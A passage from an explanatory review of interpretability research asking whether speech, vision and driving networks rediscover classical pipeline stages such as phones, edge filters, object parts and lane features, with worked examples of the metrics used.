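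To see how closely clusters match phones, they used three scores. Here is an invented example with 100 frames, two phones and three clusters.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames of "s" | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Frames of "z" | 0 | 5 | 35 |

Phone purity is the share of frames labelled correctly if each cluster takes the name of its most common phone: (30 + 25 + 35) / 100 = 90%. Cluster purity is the share of frames that fall in the most common cluster for their phone: (30 + 35) / 100 = 65%. Splitting clusters more finely tends to raise phone purity and lower cluster purity. If every frame had its own cluster, phone purity would be a meaningless 100%. The third score, phone-normalised mutual information, is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that disappears once the cluster is known:

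PNMI = 1 − H(phone | cluster) / H(phone)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example PNMI is about 58%.

Using 500 clusters in each case, Hsu and colleagues report a PNMI of about 28% for MFCCs, 64% for layer 6 of the first network and 70% for layer 9 of the second. The rise can't be due to a difference in the number of clusters. Phones are therefore much easier to find in these networks than in the acoustic features, which answers the main objection to the DeepSpeech2 result.

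However, HuBERT does inherit something from the old pipeline, because its first labels come from MFCCs, which engineers designed to separate what is said from who is saying it (Huo and Dunbar, 2025, *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*). HuBERT is also trained to predict a category for every hidden frame, so it was bound to form categories of some kind, though not necessarily ones resembling phones.

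### What decides where the phones are

Similar networks differ in the depth at which they carry phone information, whereas one might expect a similar depth if phones were a natural stage in processing speech. Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) examined 11 models in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*. Phone and word information faded in the top layers of wav2vec 2.0 but stayed strong in the upper layers of HuBERT and its relatives. In an untrained network the representations hardly changed from layer to layer, so the differences come from training, not the architecture.

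Huo and Dunbar found that HuBERT's extra round of relabelling prevented a steep loss of phone information in the later layers. They trained HuBERT-type networks on the first and second sets of cluster labels, using both HuBERT's objective and wav2vec 2.0's with each set. Under either objective, phone information dropped steeply after layer 9 in networks trained on the first set, much as in wav2vec 2.0, but not in those trained on the second. Training wav2vec 2.0 for twice as long made no comparable difference. The extra round of relabelling also reduced information about the speaker in the final layers.

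The most detailed account of how phones develop comes from Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*. They trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from scratch and probed every layer of copies saved during training. After 100 training steps, the best layer of either network gave an F1 score of only about 0.18 for telling 38 phones apart. By the end, the score was 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.76 for HuBERT. A probe could already find the boundaries between phones with an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 steps, and the final scores were only 0.76 and 0.79. Identifying phones takes learning, but finding their boundaries seems to need little more than detecting a sudden change in the sound, even though it sounds like a stage in its own right.

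Tanibata and colleagues also confirmed that the training labels determine which layer makes phones easiest to read. After 250,000 updates, that was layer 5 when HuBERT trained on its first labels and layer 9 when it trained on its second. The position of HuBERT's "phone layer" therefore partly reflects how its makers chose the labels.

### Spoken captions and pictures

DAVEnet learns, without transcripts, to tell whether an image and a spoken caption belong together. Hsu, Harwath and Glass (2019), in *Transfer Learning from Audio-Visual Grounding to Speech Recognition*, summarise several earlier studies that found phone-like detectors in the layers near the input and detectors for meaningful words near the output. This resembles the traditional pipeline more closely than anything in wav2vec 2.0, because the final task concerns meaning and the order of the stages doesn't reverse.

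Their own experiment supports this. They trained ordinary speech recognisers on features from each of the four blocks of layers in a deeper version of the network. On clean speech, the recognisers got 2.9%, 4.2%, 7.2% and 15.0% of words wrong with features from the first to fourth blocks, compared with 4.0% for standard acoustic features. Phone information evidently declines in the layers closer to meaning. On speech with added noise, features from the second block cut errors from 51% to 25%, so this block represents the content of speech in a way that depends less on recording conditions.

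Hsu, Harwath and Glass attribute the order, with phones before words, partly to the task and partly to the network's design. A caption's meaning depends on its words, which in turn depend on their phones. Each convolutional layer also combines information from a longer stretch of sound than the layer below, so short units are likely to come before long ones however the network is trained. This makes the order weaker evidence that the network rediscovered these stages, but it doesn't explain why the short units resemble phones.

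### Whisper and the division between sound and context

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, uses a more recent version of the sound-to-text approach. Its encoder turns audio into vectors, and its decoder turns those into text. *BrainWhisperer* (2026), which adapts Whisper to decode speech from brain recordings, cites studies in which Whisper's encoder represents phones in its earlier layers and words in its deeper ones. *BrainWhisperer* adds a layer partway up to predict phones, so any phones in the adapted model don't count as a rediscovery.

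*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) found that context influences word choice in both Whisper's encoder and its decoder, so the two don't correspond neatly to the old acoustic model and language model. The researchers made 700 synthetic recordings in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a likelier one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". The large version of Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the activity in parts of the network with activity recorded while Whisper processed white noise. Doing this in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and doing it in the decoder restored the word in 126.

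In a classical recogniser, the preference for "rice" would come from the language model, but in Whisper the encoder seems to contribute as well. Probes of the encoder's last layer support this, since they could distinguish pairs of word categories, such as countries and clothing, with 85.6% accuracy on average. White noise is an imprecise intervention, and when two words are almost equally likely, nearly any disturbance might change which one Whisper chooses. Still, Glazer and colleagues have good evidence that context affects Whisper's processing at an earlier stage than it would in a classical recogniser. Their experiment didn't alter phone information specifically, so it doesn't show whether Whisper relies on phones to choose its words.

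### Changing the sounds inside a network

A few recent experiments do alter information about speech sounds directly. *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) examined phonological features, the properties that distinguish phones. The sounds "d" and "t" differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and so do "b" and "p". If a network represents voicing as a direction, subtracting the vector for "t" from the vector for "d" and adding the difference to the vector for "p" should give a vector close to the one for "b". The paper counted such an analogy as successful if the result was closer to the target phone than other phones were, though not as close as another example of the target. On English, analogies succeeded 94% of the time in HuBERT's last layer, 92% in the last layer of the related WavLM and 61% in the best layer of wav2vec 2.0, compared with 19% for MFCCs and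 0% for a spectrogram. WavLM, trained only on English, scored 93% on recordings from 95 other languages.

They then added these directions to WavLM's vectors and turned the result back into audio. Adding more of the voicing direction made a consonant gradually more voiced, and the directions for all eight features they tested changed the sound as expected. The audio came from a separate synthesiser they had trained for the purpose, so the experiment shows that the direction encodes voicing, but not that WavLM uses it for its own predictions.

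The clearest evidence that networks use information about phones comes from models trained on text. English has "a house" but "an hour", so the choice of article depends on the next word's first sound, not its first letter. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) identifies a direction for this distinction and changes it at the point where a language model picks the article. In the later layers of three models, this intervention flipped the choice in up to 84 to 90% of cases. The result covers only the contrast between vowels and consonants, which is far from a full set of phones. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which an edit to the encoder's state should make the decoder produce a word with one phone replaced. That network receives phones as input,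 so even a perfect score would not show that networks rediscover them.

### Phones, smaller pieces or sounds in context

The units these networks learn match phones only loosely. HuBERT's 500 clusters far outnumber the 40 or so phones of English. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues, 2023) concluded that such clusters correspond to events smaller than a phone, with vowels spread over more clusters than consonants on average. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (Sicherman and Adi, 2023) found that the same phone falls into different clusters in different contexts. This matters for speech language models, which learn to predict the next cluster as a text model predicts the next word. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language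 Modeling Pre-training* (2025) reports that using more clusters gives each phone a more specific set of them, without scattering it among unrelated ones.

In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the effect of context. They found that a single frame carries information about the previous and next phones as well as the current one. To get a direction for "the previous phone is voiced", they subtracted the average vector for frames that follow a voiceless phone from the average for frames that follow a voiced one. This direction was nearly at right angles to the one for "the current phone is voiced", so a frame's vector can encode both facts without mixing them up. The information also switched from one position to the next at about the boundaries that human annotators had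 marked, rather than after a fixed time.

Choi and colleagues suggest that self-supervised models may have rediscovered a structure similar to the triphones that many recognisers used before neural networks took over. A triphone models a phone between a particular pair of neighbours, because a "k" before "ee" differs from a "k" before "oo". If the networks do have a similar structure, they store it differently. With 40 phones there are 64,000 possible triphones, which engineers had to merge into groups to make them manageable. A network that adds together separate parts for the previous, current and next phone needs only 120 parts, and fewer if it builds each phone from shared features such as voicing.

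It is harder to tell from this evidence whether a network represents phones or features. If it represents features such as voicing and nasality, a probe will be able to identify phones, since each phone is a combination of features. If it instead has a well-organised set of phones, it will also contain directions that look like features. Choi and colleagues tested only one inventory of features, from the PanPhon database, and they acknowledge that their directions may reflect consistent phonetic differences between groups of sounds rather than the features linguists define.

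## The case from vision: edges, textures, parts and objects

In vision, researchers can display a network's first-layer filters as small images and compare them with the filters that engineers used to design. The comparison gets harder with depth because deeper filters act on the output of other filters and can't be displayed in the same way.

### Hand-designed edges, histograms and parts

An edge filter is a small grid of weights. To apply it, a program lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products. With a single row of weights (−1, −1, 1, 1), pixels of brightness (10, 10, 90, 90) give 160, and a uniform grey patch gives 0. The Gabor filter is a smoother version, with parallel stripes that fade out away from the centre:

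g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

Here u = x cos θ + y sin θ is the distance from the centre across the stripes, and v is the distance along them. The angle θ sets the filter's orientation, λ the width of the stripes, σ how quickly they fade, and γ how elongated the filter is. The phase φ shifts the stripes. When φ is 0 degrees, the filter responds to a thin bright line, and when φ is 90 degrees, it responds to a boundary between a light area and a dark one.

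SIFT describes the surroundings of a distinctive point in an image. At each of 16 × 16 positions around the point, it compares the brightness of neighbouring pixels to get the strength and direction of the local edge. It measures these directions relative to the dominant one, so rotating the image makes little difference. It then divides the positions into a 4 × 4 grid of regions and, within each region, adds up the edge strengths in eight ranges of direction. This gives a vector of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, and scaling it to unit length cancels changes in contrast. Because each region keeps only totals, an edge can move a few pixels without changing the description much.

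HOG computes similar histograms over a regular grid that covers the whole image, without rotating them. A HOG template assigns a weight to each edge direction in each cell. A template for a bicycle wheel would have large weights for horizontal edges at the top and bottom and for vertical edges at the sides. *Inner-Scene Similarities as a Contextual Cue for Object Detection* (2017) credits SIFT and HOG with most of the progress in object detection during the decade before neural networks took over.

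The deformable part model uses HOG templates for the root and for each of the parts, usually about eight. It has a separate set of templates for each common appearance of an object, such as the side view of a car, and a program slides them over the image at many sizes.

### Edge filters in the first layer

AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives its error rate as 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, with separate weights for red, green and blue. The weights started as random numbers, but after training, many of the filters looked like Gabor filters with various angles and stripe widths, and others looked like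 blobs of colour.

AlexNet's design also affected these filters. Its two halves ran on separate graphics processors, with few connections between them. In every run, the filters on one processor became largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other became largely colour-specific.

AlexNet's first layer and the pooling step after it are together the closest match to a HOG cell. Pooling keeps the largest response in each small neighbourhood, while a HOG histogram adds responses up, but both tolerate small shifts. HOG also divides the directions evenly, whereas AlexNet's filters vary in stripe width and colour as well as direction.

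Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, write that networks trained on natural images all tend to learn such first-layer filters, whatever the dataset or training objective. They add that researchers who get anything else suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. Their suspicion shows how regular the finding is, but researchers who treat other filters as a fault will also tend to remove them before publishing. Zeiler and Fergus did something like this when they found that AlexNet's first layer had few filters for medium-width stripes. They reduced the filters to 7 pixels wide and spaced them more closely, which gave cleaner filters and better accuracy. Edge filters don't always appear in the first layer. In the network that *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) examined, they appeared only in the third.

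Yosinski and colleagues also tested whether early features are general-purpose, as SIFT and HOG were. They randomly split ImageNet's categories into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the categories in B. As a control, they did the same with the first n layers of network B.

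Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. However, the control networks also lost accuracy when the researchers froze three to six layers, even though those layers came from a network trained on the same categories. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to features in neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other in ways the new layers could not relearn. They attribute most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 to this effect, and most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 to features too specific to A. The first two layers therefore resemble the reusable front end of an old vision system, while the middle layers are harder to separate from the layers after them than a hand-designed stage would be.

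### Textures, faces and whole objects

Zeiler and Fergus devised a way to show which pattern in an image activates a filter in a deeper layer. They picked one strong response in the layer, set all the others to zero, and ran the network's steps backwards to the pixels. Pooling discards the position of each maximum, so they recorded those positions during the forward pass and used them on the way back. This produced a faint image of the parts of the input that contributed to the response. They repeated this for the nine images that activated each filter most.

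In the modified AlexNet, layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had filters for text and for textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had filters for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 for whole objects in various poses, such as keyboards and dogs. This is close to the old sequence, with textures added between edges and parts. One layer-5 filter didn't fit the pattern, since it responded to the grass behind various objects.

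*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) points out a weakness of such methods, which is that the people who devise them usually judge the pictures themselves. Zeiler and Fergus also ran a test that depended less on judgement. They took five pictures of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and checked whether the network's representation changed in the same way each time. A lower score means more consistent changes. At layer 5 the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random patches. At layer 7 the scores for the eyes and nose were 0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073 for random patches. The network had no labels for eyes or noses, yet at layer 5 it represented them fairly consistently from dog to dog, although five dogs are a very small sample.

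### Object detectors in networks trained on scenes

Training a network to name dogs directly encourages it to develop dog detectors. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) tested whether object detectors also develop in a network trained only to name scenes. They trained the AlexNet design on 2.4 million pictures, each labelled only with one of 205 types of scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". They then showed online workers the image regions that most activated each unit (one filter's output across the image) and asked them to name what the regions had in common.

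Units in early layers were mostly labelled as detecting colours and simple elements such as horizontal lines, while later layers had more units for objects and scenes. After pooling, the last convolutional layer had 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet's object labels had fewer object detectors than the scene network, but more detectors for object parts.

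The network tended to detect the objects most useful for recognising scenes. The number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in pictures of scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the best clue to the type of scene. This supports the view that the network recognises scenes partly by their objects, as an engineer might have designed it to. But 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relies on textures or parts.

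### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a score. They assembled a collection of images, called Broden, in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each unit, they mark the places where its response is in the top 0.5% and compare them with the outlines of each concept:

IoU = area in both the unit's region and the concept's outline / area in either

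If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score is 50 / 200 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size exceed it if they share about 8% of their area. According to Bau and colleagues, changing the threshold affects the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

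Network Dissection found that colours and textures dominated AlexNet's first two layers, and that more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Human raters accepted 71% of its labels for interpretable units in layer 5 but only 37% in layer 1, so the method is less reliable for early layers. Its dataset, Broden, has no category for edges, so it can't confirm edge detection, the first step of the classical sequence.

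Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 outputs of layer 5 in a scene network, making each new output a mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it afterwards classifies images exactly as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts that had a single-unit detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual units more than chance would explain, although good classification doesn't require it.

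*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later applied the method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, again trained on scenes. The units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the counts were 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts peaked at that earlier layer and the number of objects at the last one. This fits the old order of parts before objects, but only weakly, since both layers contain many parts and many objects.

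A unit can be a fairly good detector of an object despite a low overlap score. One unit in the last layer scored only 0.09 for overlap with aeroplanes, but a simple threshold on its response separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The 2020 study also removed units by setting their output to zero. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy across all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This is better evidence than most probing results because it shows that the network uses these units and that what they detect is relevant to the task.

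### A part model rewritten as a network

Girshick and colleagues rewrote the deformable part model as a network in which an ordinary convolution matches the root and part templates against the image, and a form of pooling finds the best position for each part. Ordinary max pooling takes the highest score within a fixed window, which is equivalent to applying a penalty of zero inside the window and infinity outside it, while the part model uses a penalty that grows with distance.

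Suppose a wheel template scores 1, 2, 3, 8 and 2 at five neighbouring positions. The wheel is expected at the middle position, and the penalty for placing it elsewhere is twice the squared distance. The best placement is one position to the right, where the wheel contributes 8 − 2 = 6. Max pooling over the middle three positions would give 8, because it applies no penalty. Another convolution, whose weights are all 0 or 1, adds the root's score to the scores of the parts at their usual offsets. A final step takes the maximum over the different appearances of the object.

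They then replaced HOG with features from the fifth layer of AlexNet and measured detection on a standard set of photographs using mean average precision, a score that is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Adding eight parts raised the score from 25.2% to 33.7% with HOG, but only from 43.3% to 44.4% with the learned features. Taking the maximum of each learned feature over a small neighbourhood, with no explicit parts, gave 45.2%.

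Girshick and colleagues suggest that layer 5 already works as a shared set of parts, since some of its filters responded to things like a cat's head or a person's face. Alternatively, extra part templates may add little because each filter in that layer covers a large patch, 163 pixels square, whatever the filter responds to. Unlike HOG features, in which a face is visible at every scale, the face filter in layer 5 responded strongly only within a narrow range of sizes.

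### How a network builds a curve detector

All of these studies infer a unit's function from what activates it or from what happens without it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the weights between units to see how one feature produces the next. One of its main examples, from Google's image classifier InceptionV1, was a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle.

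Such a neuron receives input mainly from simpler detectors of lines and curves in the layer before. Its response at position (x, y) is

response(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ wₖ(i, j) · aₖ(x + i, y + j))

where aₖ is the output of early detector k, the offsets i and j run over a 5 × 5 grid, and b is a constant. The weights wₖ from an early detector of similar orientation are positive along an arc in the shape of the curve and slightly negative or zero around it. Short pieces of curve in the right places therefore add up to a strong response. Weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the response. For a curve detector of another orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match.

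This is very similar to a HOG template, which also assigns a weight to each edge direction at each position. The main differences are that training determined the weights and that some of the inputs are already slightly curved.

Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what activates them:

- They started from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to increase a neuron's response, a technique called feature visualisation. The result was an image of curves.
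- The ImageNet photographs that activated a neuron most contained curves of the expected orientation.
- Artificial curves activated it, while straight lines and sharp corners did not do so strongly.
- When they rotated a photograph, the neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation took over.

The other three tests concern the weights. The incoming weights implement a recognisable method for detecting curves, and the outgoing ones lead to detectors for circles, spirals and other curved shapes. Finally, the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the method. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report that the hand-made neurons respond much like the learned ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations. This is the most demanding of the seven tests, because a wrong account of the method would probably have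 produced neurons that behave differently. But the hand-made version handles colour and texture less well, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

A neuron in the middle layers of InceptionV1 resembles the part model. It responds to cars, with positive weights for window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and for wheel detectors in the lower part, a layout an engineer could have designed. The next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, instead of keeping it in a dedicated car neuron. No classical pipeline stored its intermediate results this way. Olah and colleagues think this saves neurons, since cars and dogs rarely appear together and later layers can usually separate the two.

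Some learned features also had no hand-designed counterpart. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, from the same project, describes 15 neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues think these neurons help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected to find them, but easily understood their purpose once they had.

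### The growing field of view

As in DAVEnet's speech layers, the order from small features to large ones is partly a consequence of the convolutional design. The area of the image that can affect a unit, its receptive field, grows with depth, and its width follows from the widths of the filters and pooling windows:

width at layer l = width at layer l−1 + (kₗ − 1) · S

Here kₗ is the width of the layer's own window, and S is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring units in the layer below. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart, and the pooling window after them is 3 units wide, so each pooling unit receives input from a patch 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. A unit with so small a patch can't recognise a dog in a picture 224 pixels wide, so AlexNet's design couldn't have put whole-object detectors first.

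Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of this area each unit actually responds to. They covered a small patch of an image at each of about 5,000 positions and recorded how the unit's response changed.

| Layer | Maximum width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
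| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

The measured widths are almost the same in the two networks, even though one was trained on scenes and the other on objects. This suggests that the size of the features at each depth depends mostly on the network's design. The design may also explain the order of parts and objects in VGG-16, because the maximum width grows from 132 to 196 pixels between the layer with the most parts and the layer with the most objects.

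A large receptive field makes object detectors possible, but the training task strongly influences whether they appear. Bau and colleagues (2017) compared versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, on tasks such as colouring in grey photographs or putting video frames in order. The fifth layers of these networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, although their receptive fields were as large as those in networks trained with labels.

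### Vision transformers

A vision transformer provides a better test because its design doesn't force early features to be local. It divides the image into patches and gives each patch a vector, much as BERT gives one to each word. From the first layer on, each patch's vector can take in information from any other. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) examined four such models, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. One learned from category labels, one (CLIP) from captions, and two (DINOv2 and MAE) from images alone.

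They labelled the neurons automatically. For each neuron, they found the images that activated it most, out of about 113,000. They then used CLIP to pick, from 20,000 common English words, the one that fitted those images better than it fitted images in general. They kept only the more reliable labels, which left a little over 300 neurons per layer, and sorted these labels into categories such as colours, textures and objects.

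In all four models, colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The early layers had fewer than 100 different concepts, and this number roughly doubled in later layers. In the model trained on category labels, 19 first-layer neurons were labelled "green", whereas late layers rarely had more than two neurons with the same label.

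A gradually widening field of view therefore can't fully explain the order from simple to complex. Depth may still impose some of that order, because each layer can do only a limited amount of computation, and detecting a dog takes more steps than detecting green. The labels are weaker evidence, because people in an earlier user study of the labelling method judged only around 55 to 80% of its descriptions to be fitting. The labels also came from a general vocabulary with no category for edges, so they don't show that transformers begin with anything like Gabor filters.

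Other studies of transformers found broadly similar results. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that parts of the attention mechanism in self-supervised vision transformers can pick out whole objects without labels for them. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) found features for repetitive textures in the early layers of a transformer, and then for curtains, mesh and grass. Another early feature, which has no equivalent in SIFT or HOG, responded to the last patch in each row of the image, whatever the picture showed.

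There is much less evidence that parts come before objects. Dorszewski and colleagues had no separate category for parts, so their results don't test that step. The examples from the later layers in *From Noise to Narrative* include both body parts (human fingers and dog ears) and a complete instrument, the odometer.

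## Driving and robot control: lanes, objects and keypoints

In a conventional driving system, the perception stage passes the positions of lanes, vehicles and traffic lights to later stages. A robot arm's vision system passes on the pose (position and orientation) of the object the arm has to handle. A network trained to turn camera images directly into steering or motor commands has no such interface, but the right command usually depends on the same quantities. Systems trained with labels for lanes and objects can't show that a network rediscovers these quantities, because the labels teach the system to produce them.

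### Keypoints in a robot's vision layers

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, trained a PR2 robot to hang a coat hanger on a rack, put a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and screw a cap onto a bottle. Twenty times a second, a network with 92,000 parameters receives a camera image and the current state of the arm, and outputs a torque for each of the arm's seven joints. It has to infer the position of the rack, cube, nail or bottle from the image.

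The network begins with three convolutional layers, the last of which produces 32 feature maps, each a grid of 109 × 109 responses. Image classifiers often pool such maps, which discards exact positions. Levine and colleagues instead reduced each map to a single point in the image, using a step called the spatial softmax. If a(i, j) is the map's response in row i and column j, the step turns the responses into weights that add up to 1:

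s(i, j) = exp(a(i, j)) / Σ exp(a(i′, j′)), with the sum over the whole map

The feature point is the average position under these weights:

x = Σ s(i, j) · j and y = Σ s(i, j) · i

Here is an invented map with three rows and three columns.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials are 20.1 for the 3, 7.4 for the 2 and 1 for each of the seven zeros, which add up to 34.5. Dividing by this total gives the strongest cell a weight of 0.58, its neighbour 0.21 and each of the others 0.03. The column numbers of the seven zeros add up to 13, so x = (3 × 20.1 + 2 × 7.4 + 13) / 34.5 = 2.55. The same calculation for the rows gives y = 2, so the point lies in the middle row, between the second and third columns. The rest of the network receives only the 32 points and the state of the arm.

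The formula gives a point for any map. A map of zeros gives the centre of the grid, and two equally strong responses at opposite edges give a point halfway between them, where there may be nothing of interest. An untrained network of this design therefore also has 32 keypoints, and only their locations can be evidence of learning. Levine and colleagues call it a drastic simplification to assume that each feature is always visible and appears only once.

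Levine and colleagues also pretrained the vision layers before end-to-end training began. They initialized the first layer with filters from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The robot then held the target object in its left gripper, moved it through random positions and recorded about 1,000 images. The gripper's position gave the object's pose in each image, and the vision layers were trained to predict that pose. The researchers then added the layers that control the arm, trained those alone, and then trained the whole network to reproduce the actions of simpler controllers that had access to the object's true position.

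The vision layers were thus trained to predict the object's pose, the output a perception stage would have produced, so their ability to locate objects is not a rediscovery. The spatial softmax also made that task easier. The average error was 1.30 cm, compared with 4.75 cm when an ordinary fully connected layer replaced it.

The changes during end-to-end training are more informative. Levine and colleagues compared the full method with two versions that froze the vision layers after pose training. One passed on the feature points, and the other only the predicted pose, as a classical pipeline would. The table gives success rates with objects in the training positions.

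| Task | End-to-end | Fixed feature points | Predicted pose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100% | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Shape cube | 96.3% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Toy hammer | 91.1% | 62.2% | 8.9% |
| Bottle cap | 88.9% | 55.6% | – |

The predicted pose was accurate to about a centimetre, while many of the tasks allow errors of only a few millimetres. End-to-end training also put more feature points on the target object and the arm and fewer on the background. On the bottle task, the pose network found points only along the bottle's right edge, while the end-to-end network had points on both sides and one on the cap.

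This is mild evidence against rediscovery, since training started from something like a perception stage and moved away from it. But it didn't move very far. Visual servoing, an older technique, also guides a robot by points in the camera image. Engineers often chose those points by hand, and they might plausibly have picked the new ones.

### PilotNet's lane lines and cars

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained PilotNet, a driving network from Nvidia, without object labels. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, they used about 72 hours of driving and paired each camera image with the human driver's steering. They expressed steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so that driving straight has the value 0. The network computes this number from the image using five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered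 about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

The designers deliberately avoided a separate perception stage. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), which describes a later version that outputs a trajectory, reports that they had observed hand-designed interfaces failing to pass on crucial information. However, the training data strongly favoured learning to represent the lane. Bojarski and colleagues added images that simulated a car off-centre or at an angle, with a steering label that would bring it back within two seconds. The right label for these images depends mostly on the car's position in its lane.

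Bojarski and colleagues first presented feature maps from the network's first two layers. The maps clearly showed the road's outline for a picture of an unpaved road, but contained mostly noise for a picture of a forest. They conclude that the network learned to detect the outlines of roads on its own. Two pictures are limited evidence, though, and the usual first-layer edge filters would also trace the border of a road and respond all over a forest.

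A year later, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, looked for the parts of an image that influence the steering. They averaged the feature maps in each convolutional layer, enlarged the deepest average to the size of the one before it, and multiplied the two. Repeating this down to the input gives a saliency map, in which a pixel is bright only if the responses at its location are strong in every layer. The method relies on the idea, stated explicitly by Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) in *VisualBackProp*, that deeper feature maps contain less and less information irrelevant to the output.

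The maps highlighted lane lines, the bases of cars and, on a road without markings, the grass at the edge. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed the training data contained no such vehicle. They did not highlight a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing, which matters little for steering.

This calculation doesn't use the steering output, so the map shows only where the convolutional layers respond strongly, and those regions may not determine the steering. Bojarski and colleagues tested whether they do by shifting parts of 200 images sideways. When they shifted the salient regions with a 30-pixel margin and left the rest of the image in place, the steering changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

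This test makes the saliency maps good evidence of which pixels matter, but they can't establish what the network represents at those pixels. It might represent a parked car as a car, as an obstacle or merely as a dark line along the edge of the usable road. The maps highlighted the bases of cars, which fits the last possibility quite well. The test also doesn't separate the effect of lane lines from that of vehicles, because the researchers moved all the salient regions together.

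### Probing for pedestrians and red lights

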